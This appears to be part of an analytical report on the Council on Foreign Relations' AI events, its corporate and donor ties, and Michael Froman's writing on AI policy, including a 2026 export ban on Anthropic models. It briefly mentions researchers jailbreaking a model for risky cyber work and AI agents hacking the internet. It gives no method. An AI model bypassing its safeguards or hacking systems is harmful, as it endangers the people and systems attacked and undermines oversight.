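| Date | Speakers | Presider |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Panel on how AI is changing business, defense and democracy | Kat Duffy |
| October 2024 | Nathaniel Fick, US ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy | Michael Froman |
| October 2024 | Panel with Google, Palantir and a US intelligence official | Akhil Iyer of Shield Capital |
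| Fiscal year 2025 | Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia | Not given in CFR's annual report |
| March 2025 | Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | Michael Froman |
| December 2025 | Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer of Meta | Not given in CFR's annual report |
| Fiscal year 2026 | Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind | In conversation with Sebastian Mallaby |
| November 2026 | Panel on AI safety and governance | Dave Lee of Bloomberg Opinion |

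At the 2023 panel, Michael Chui of McKinsey told members that AI and other technologies might automate about 30 percent of current work activities in the United States by 2030, the midpoint of a wide range, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Series on Emerging Technology, U.S. Foreign Policy, and World Order*. He expected plenty of work to remain. Less than two years later, Amodei told another CFR audience that AI would in time do everything people do. Duffy asked the questions on Chui's panel, and Froman's guest at the same conference was Rajiv Shah, president of the Rockefeller Foundation.

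Fick's interview was the keynote of the next year's conference for term members. The panel with Google and Palantir was also held there, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Twenty-Ninth Term Member Conference*. Iyer, who presided over the panel, worked for an investment firm and introduced some of the panelists as friends. Such ties are natural at a membership organization, but they make hard questions less likely.

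Huang spoke in the CEO Speaker Series about AI and the geopolitics of sustainable computing, and Froman named him as one of the year's highlights. The series is not mainly about technology. Earlier guests on CFR's *CEO Speaker Series* page include the heads of Chevron, Moody's and United Airlines. The three chief executives CFR lists for the series in fiscal year 2026 all came from finance and payments: Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase, Jane Fraser of Citi and Michael Miebach of Mastercard, Froman's former employer. AI executives spoke elsewhere that year, mostly in California.

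CFR's main event in Silicon Valley is an annual symposium in Menlo Park. In December 2024 the program included site visits for the first time, and the roughly two hundred participants could visit Anthropic and OpenAI. A year later, participants could choose among Meta, Palantir, Salesforce, the satellite company Planet Labs and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Wang spoke in one of the keynote conversations in 2025. Ruth Porat, president and chief investment officer of Alphabet and Google, discussed the state of AI with two British ministers, Liz Kendall and Peter Kyle. CFR also runs a briefing series for young technologists in the Bay Area, to bring Silicon Valley and Washington closer together. Hassabis's event was held in San Francisco with the lecture series City Arts and Lectures, after Mallaby's book about him was published.

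Some speakers come from outside the industry. In fiscal year 2026 Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal and a well-known critic of large technology companies, spoke with Blair Effron, a vice chairman of CFR's Board. In November 2026 CFR held a panel on the dealings between the White House's superintelligence task force and the leading AI companies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists the speakers as Duffy, Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and Alexandra Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology, none of whom worked for an AI company.

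Officials have also come to CFR to talk about technology. In January 2025, David Feith, then senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, took part in an opening session for a conference on China. Froman's interviews with officials are more often about economics and security. CFR's last two annual reports show him interviewing Robert Lighthizer, a former trade representative; Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund; and three former national security advisors.

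### Corporate members, donors and the Board

Companies can join CFR for $50,000, $75,000 or $100,000 a year, and more than a hundred have done so. At the lowest level, Bronze, a company gets a one-hour private briefing from a fellow on a subject that matters to it. A Gold member gets four briefings, one of which can be with Froman, and six seats at dinners with CFR's Board. Gold members can also use a briefing to entertain a client. CFR's *Corporate and CEO Programs* page offers executives "early insight" into geopolitical trends and private dinners with policymakers and CFR's leaders.

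The Council on Foreign Relations' *Corporate Members* (2026) lists Nvidia, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Salesforce and TikTok as Bronze members in July 2026. Amazon, Google and Meta were members in January 2025, according to *Council on Foreign Relations (CFR)*, a profile by InfluenceWatch, a website that tracks the funding of nonprofits. In fiscal year 2026, Nvidia and Google hosted an "AI boot camp" in Silicon Valley for major CFR benefactors. CFR's fellows disagree about export controls, and Nvidia has a large stake in the question because the controls limit where it can sell its chips.

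Porat, a Google executive, is the closest tie because she sits on the Board, which appoints CFR's president. She is therefore one of the people Froman answers to, although the Board had 36 members in July 2025. James Manyika, also of Google, had just left the Board. Porat gave $50,000 to $99,999 to CFR's Annual Fund in 2025–26, and Manyika gave $10,000 to $24,999, according to CFR's *2025–26 Donor Listing* (2026).

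The Council on Foreign Relations' *Donor Listing 2024–25* (2025) names no AI laboratory. It covers gifts to the Annual Fund and to particular programs, but not corporate dues, and some donors are anonymous. It lists Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, as a donor to the Studies Program and Marc Benioff, chief executive of Salesforce, as an in-kind donor. Schmidt also wrote for *Foreign Affairs* that year.

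### Whether the ties soften the questions

These ties could affect CFR without anyone asking for a favor. If a presider embarrasses a chief executive, CFR may lose a member company, a donor or a future guest. Losing guests matters even if they give CFR no money, because members join largely to hear them. CFR members had visited Anthropic's offices three months before Froman interviewed Amodei, and CFR had good reason to want to be welcome there again.

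CFR argues that corporate dues help keep it independent because they are unrestricted, so a company cannot tie them to a particular study. It also says its income is diverse. The endowment, just under $670 million in 2025, pays for a sizable part of its operations. The corporate program brought in $6.5 million in fiscal year 2025. The Annual Fund raised $11.1 million and covered 13 percent of the operating budget, which implies a budget of about $85 million. Corporate revenue therefore equaled between 7 and 8 percent of the budget, and a single Gold membership just over 0.1 percent.

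The argument about size is convincing for any one company's dues. The argument about restrictions is weaker, because a company can decline to renew an unrestricted membership as easily as it can stop funding a project. CFR also tells companies that only 65 percent of their dues is tax-deductible, presumably because the rest pays for services.

CFR can better defend itself by pointing to what its fellows write. Nvidia pays dues to CFR, but CFR fellow Chris McGuire argues for denying China the chips that Nvidia would like to sell. According to InfluenceWatch, critics attacked CFR in 2019 for taking $12 million from the billionaire Leonard Blavatnik, and his family foundation is still on the donor list. CFR may have kept accepting his money because it was standing firm under public pressure or because it was reluctant to turn money away.

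Froman's interview with Amodei gives limited support to the worry about soft questions. Froman raised the charge of marketing, put the main objections to export controls to Amodei and got him to admit that testing cannot prove a model safe. He was gentlest where Anthropic's commercial interests were at stake, on export controls and the company's requests to the White House. But there is no record of Anthropic paying CFR at the time, and there are simpler explanations for his gentleness. He covered nine topics in half an hour, which left little time for follow-up questions, and CFR's events are meant to let guests explain themselves. He might well have interviewed a chief executive with no ties to CFR the same way.

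The Amodei transcript also shows only what CFR does in public. Corporate members pay mainly for access to private briefings and dinners, which CFR advertises as off the record. Outsiders cannot find out what Froman tells a Gold corporate member during the hour it gets with him, or what the company asks for.

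## How Froman presents AI as a foreign-policy issue

Froman makes his case for treating AI as a foreign-policy issue in interviews and in *The World This Week*, his Friday newsletter. In 2023 he listed AI as one of several priorities. In 2025 he talked about it mainly as part of the competition with China, and by 2026 he was writing about who should control AI and whether the public would accept it.

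### Competition and leverage in 2025

In March 2025 Time asked Froman how high a priority the AI race with China was for him. "Very high," he said, because it involves economic security, technological leadership and national security. He also argued that governments can no longer handle such issues alone. The Pentagon used to set requirements and order a weapon from a few large companies, but now it is trying to keep up with private firms that develop AI and drones. Froman thought officials and companies therefore had to work together in new ways, and that CFR could help because its members come from both groups. The argument is sensible, but it also serves CFR's interests because CFR sells corporate memberships. Froman also told Time that he had already launched CFR's technology initiative, although it was still only planned.

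Around the time of Donald Trump's AI summit in July 2025, Froman wrote in *China, the United States, and the AI Race* that the West had taken some comfort in believing that the United States still led in AI, even if China had become the world's factory floor. That autumn, in ChinaTalk's *CFR's Mike Froman on Détente 2.0 and Running a Think Tank* (2025), he compared the wider rivalry to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed itself. The United States can deny China its market and technology, while China can withhold rare earths and magnets. Froman thought this had produced a stalemate, because neither country could escalate without hurting itself. He expected the two to separate their advanced technologies while still trading in T-shirts and toys.

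Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, complained that CFR's Task Force on economic security had gone straight to particular industries without saying what economic security is for. Froman replied that the Task Force had used AI, quantum technology and biotechnology as test cases, and that everybody would agree the United States needs to lead in them. That overstates the agreement, since Alvin Wang Graylin objects to the idea of a race. Froman also didn't address what he had just called the real question, which is how much more the country should be willing to pay for secure supplies.

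In his 1992 dissertation on détente, the easing of tension between Washington and Moscow, Froman concluded that cooperation on shared interests had given the United States little leverage over the issues that divided the two countries. He told ChinaTalk that the same had largely proved true of China. If that also holds for AI, the United States and China should agree only on safety measures that are worth having in themselves, and should not expect them to help with Taiwan or trade.

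### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

Froman's most detailed column on AI came out of a long dispute between Anthropic and the Trump administration. Anthropic wanted to keep the Pentagon from using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad*, the Pentagon threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which would in effect let it commandeer Claude. It also threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which could have barred major defense contractors from using the company's products. The government had never before applied that label to an American company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to give in.

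In June 2026 the U.S. government used export controls to forbid any foreign national from using Anthropic's most powerful models, the "Mythos class". The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees, and extended to Claude Fable 5, a toned-down version for consumers. Froman explained in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that Americans could in theory keep using the models, but Anthropic could not quickly sort the users of such a widely distributed product by nationality, and some of the people who built and maintained the models were foreigners. Anthropic therefore disabled the models for everyone.

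Froman listed three possible explanations for the order. Anthropic may have angered the White House by sharing a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without permission. The order may have been the next step in the Pentagon dispute. Or officials may have acted because outside researchers had "jailbroken" the new model, meaning they had bypassed its safeguards, and used it for potentially dangerous cybersecurity work. Froman thought the true cause was "largely beside the point" because the order marked a turning point.

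Why officials acted matters more than he allows. If they feared jailbreaking, the country needs a way to test models before release. If they were punishing Anthropic, it needs limits on what officials can do to a company they dislike, which a testing law alone would not provide. An export control is also a poor remedy for jailbreaking, since an American who uses Fable 5 to break into a bank's computers is as dangerous as a foreigner who does.

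### Froman's conclusions and what happened next

Froman considered it settled that the government, not the companies, would decide when a model or a use of it was too dangerous. He pointed to Anthropic's two clashes with the administration. In the first, officials objected that the company was too restrictive, and in the second they found its product too dangerous to release. Both cases show that the government is willing to overrule a company, but not that it will routinely make these decisions. The Council on Foreign Relations pointed out that the White House accord of September let companies choose whether to adopt its safeguards. Much of the day-to-day judgment still rests with the developers.

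Froman's next point has held up better. The United States had no comprehensive federal law on AI, so the government could intervene only through what he called "ad hoc legal contortions", such as export controls and supply chain designations. Companies could not predict when or how far it would intervene. He added that slow regulation could hurt the AI investment boom, which depends on the assumption of rapid adoption. Around the end of June, a commentary reposted on bubbles.town similarly described an "ad hoc licensing regime". Its author was still waiting for both Fable 5 and a new OpenAI model. The September accord was voluntary and did not provide the missing legal framework.

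Froman, a former trade negotiator, wrote that the United States had shown it controlled a chokepoint in AI, as China does with magnets and Iran with the Strait of Hormuz. He said other countries now had to choose between American models they could lose access to at any moment and weaker alternatives, either their own or open-source models largely from China. He thought many might choose "AI sovereignty over serfdom" even if it meant using worse technology. That would divide the world's AI market, slow growth and frustrate Washington's plan to have its allies build on American technology.

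Froman told ChinaTalk that economic security is a matter of managing risk, and that the first rule is to diversify. A foreign ministry or bank that follows this rule will now want a supplier besides the United States.

Five days after Froman's column, Cameron Kerry, the Brookings scholar who had questioned Amodei at CFR, made a similar argument in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (2026). He wrote that the order undercut the administration's campaign to export American AI. He also noted that other countries' ambitions for sovereignty were already growing, along with their frustration with US companies and the US government. The order probably strengthened this trend, but it would be hard to measure by how much.

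But the comparison with Hormuz exaggerates American power over models. A country that loses its oil supply may have no substitute for months, while one that loses Claude can switch to a Chinese model, which Chris McGuire estimates is at most about a year behind. Nobody can take back an open-weight model once the country has downloaded it. Advanced chips are a stronger chokepoint because China cannot yet make enough for itself, let alone for export.

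Froman assumed that Anthropic would rerelease Fable 5, and the ban was indeed temporary. In November 2026 Anthropic released a successor, Claude Fable 5.2, to the public. A short interruption harms foreign customers less than a permanent one, but they still learn from it that their access depends on decisions in Washington.

### AI and globalization

In September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling on the leading AI companies to "pace the frontier", meaning to moderate how fast they develop the most capable models. Eighteen months earlier he had told Froman that he doubted either the United States or China would slow down. In *It's Déjà Vu All Over Again*, Froman wrote that the essay had attracted more attention than any AI news since the release of ChatGPT. Trump, Senator Bernie Sanders and the Chinese Communist Party all responded to it.

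Froman called AI revolutionary but found the public reaction to it "eerily familiar" from decades of argument about globalization. He thinks AI and globalization also differ, and even where he sees parallels, he often describes AI as the harder case.

Froman began with jobs. Supporters of free trade promised that it would benefit the economy as a whole, but this did not persuade people who had watched local jobs move abroad. Some AI enthusiasts go further and promise that work will become unnecessary. Froman doubts that this will reassure anyone, because people get meaning and purpose from work and few want a life of video games and basic-income checks. He acknowledged that some of the feared job losses had not yet happened. In June 2026 he had opened the Council on Foreign Relations' *Stephen C. Freidheim Symposium on Global Economics*, where speakers discussed how AI would disrupt work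 in rich countries and how poorer countries would find jobs for 1.2 billion young people.

In Freedom Frequency's *Trade and Openness Can Make Peace with Policy Goals*, published the day before Froman's column, the economist Glenn Hubbard argued that governments could make openness more acceptable by retraining workers and reviving communities in transition. The same help makes sense if AI displaces people from some occupations and leaves others intact. But retraining works only if there are other jobs to train for. If Amodei is right that AI will eventually take over the tasks in every industry, this approach will be useful only during the transition.

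Froman's second parallel between globalization and AI is about who gains. He wrote that globalization lowered prices for all Americans, but people hardly noticed, and they saw much larger gains going to big companies and investors. He expects AI to create new billionaires in San Francisco years or even decades before it raises productivity generally. He stressed that public support depends on how people *perceive* the distribution of gains. But if his forecast is right, people who see the gains as uneven would be correct for a long time. Explaining the benefits better would then do little to win their support, and governments would have to share the gains earlier or more widely.

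The third parallel is a loss of control over one's own life. Globalization replaced familiar local suppliers with supply chains run by distant strangers, and Froman thinks part of the opposition to it came from a wish to take back control. In *What Did We Get Wrong on Globalization* (2025), Dani Rodrik, an economist who has long criticized the way governments pursued globalization, also lists a popular sense of lost control among its political costs, along with elites who did not respond. His point about elites suggests giving voters more say over the rules, a remedy that Froman's account of distant supply chains does not suggest.

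Froman wrote that AI goes further because nobody understands how a neural network reaches its answers. He called such systems "fundamentally impenetrable", which is a little too strong because researchers can partly explain some of what happens inside them. But he is right that this differs from trade, since a voter who objects to a trade agreement can at least read it.

### Was globalization inevitable?

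Froman's last parallel between globalization and AI is that both have seemed inevitable. He argued that globalization owed much more to the shipping container and the spread of broadband than to any trade policy. In AI, the demand for productivity and the prospect of models that improve themselves create a similar impression that nobody can stop the technology's advance.

This is the most questionable part of the analogy. Containers made it cheap to ship goods from China, but governments decided what tariffs to charge on those goods and how much to help the workers who lost out. Rodrik quotes politicians who described globalization as "a force of nature, like wind and water" and said one might as well debate whether autumn follows summer. The first phrase is from a speech by Bill Clinton, in whose administration Froman served. Rodrik treats this language as part of what went wrong, because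 politicians who used it were telling voters that there was nothing to decide.

Froman, a former trade representative, has some reason to prefer an explanation in which technology mattered more than trade policy. The explanation also fits badly with his remarks elsewhere. He told ChinaTalk that Trump's tariffs had led countries to negotiate and make concessions most people would have thought unlikely. In June he argued that the lack of an AI law would have serious consequences, which makes sense only if law can change how the technology develops.

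AI may even be easier to steer than trade was. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), an honoree in an essay contest, argues that tariffs and export controls failed to discipline American companies in China because their business ties there were too entrenched. By contrast, only about two dozen laboratories in the two countries work at the frontier of AI, and the institutions that govern them are still new enough to shape. Governments can watch two dozen laboratories much more easily than millions of importers. This advantage will shrink if the ability to build frontier models spreads widely, as many experts in CFR's own survey expect.

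### Extreme risk and the proposed ban

None of Froman's four parallels covers the possibility that people lose control of AI systems altogether. He mentioned that danger at the start of the September column, citing recent cases of AI agents hacking the internet and researchers who put the existential risk to humanity at 10 percent. He then said the debate had almost ignored AI's benefits, such as medical research and personalized learning.

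A government that regrets a trade agreement can renegotiate it, raise tariffs or compensate the losers, even if too late for many of them. There may be no second chance after people lose control of a very capable AI system, and the danger extends beyond the country that took the risk. For these reasons, the Center for American Progress wanted the talks it urged between the United States and China to cover loss of control directly, even though it did not expect a treaty soon. Trade negotiators have relevant experience with reciprocity and enforcement, but much less with a danger that might have to be prevented the first time.

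Some campaigners want governments to go further and prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, has proposed a treaty to do this. In the last paragraph of his June column, Froman called the treaty a "rather draconian solution" and joked that Fable 5 might be able to write a solid first draft.

Supporters of a ban argue that nobody knows how to control a system much more capable than its makers, and that governments which wait for proof of the danger may act too late. The proposal faces serious objections, because governments would have to agree on what counts as superintelligence, verify that no one was secretly building it, and get China to take part. Froman raised none of these objections. He also presented the proposal as a way to make "the latest and greatest models" illegal, although a ban on superintelligence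 would not necessarily outlaw a model like Fable 5. His joke came at the end of a column about something else, so it is weak evidence of how he would judge the idea at length. But if the 10 percent estimate he later cited is even roughly right, the proposal deserves a reasoned response.

In the June column, Froman was equally brief about the law he would like to see. He called the existing system "wholly inadequate" and warned that leaving it in place would do compounding damage, from cyberattacks to slower productivity growth. Unlike McGuire, he did not say whether Congress should require licenses, tests before release or liability for harm, or how much progress he would give up for greater safety. He is free to state his own preference, but he may be reluctant to, since he is CFR's president and readers could easily mistake his opinion for the organization's.

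### AI in Froman's media work

The Council on Foreign Relations did not mention AI when it listed the subjects of Froman's media appearances in fiscal year 2026. It counted more than seventy stories and interviews featuring him, on subjects ranging from trade and tariffs to NATO and American policy toward China, Greenland, Iran, Ukraine and Venezuela. He also published guest essays in the *New York Times* previewing the World Economic Forum and the Munich Security Conference.

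The list gives only examples, and its timing understates how important AI had become to him. His column on the Anthropic order appeared four days before the fiscal year ended, and his column on globalization falls in the next fiscal year. Still, journalists mostly asked him about trade and wars, even though the Pentagon and Anthropic were in a public dispute over the military use of AI that year.
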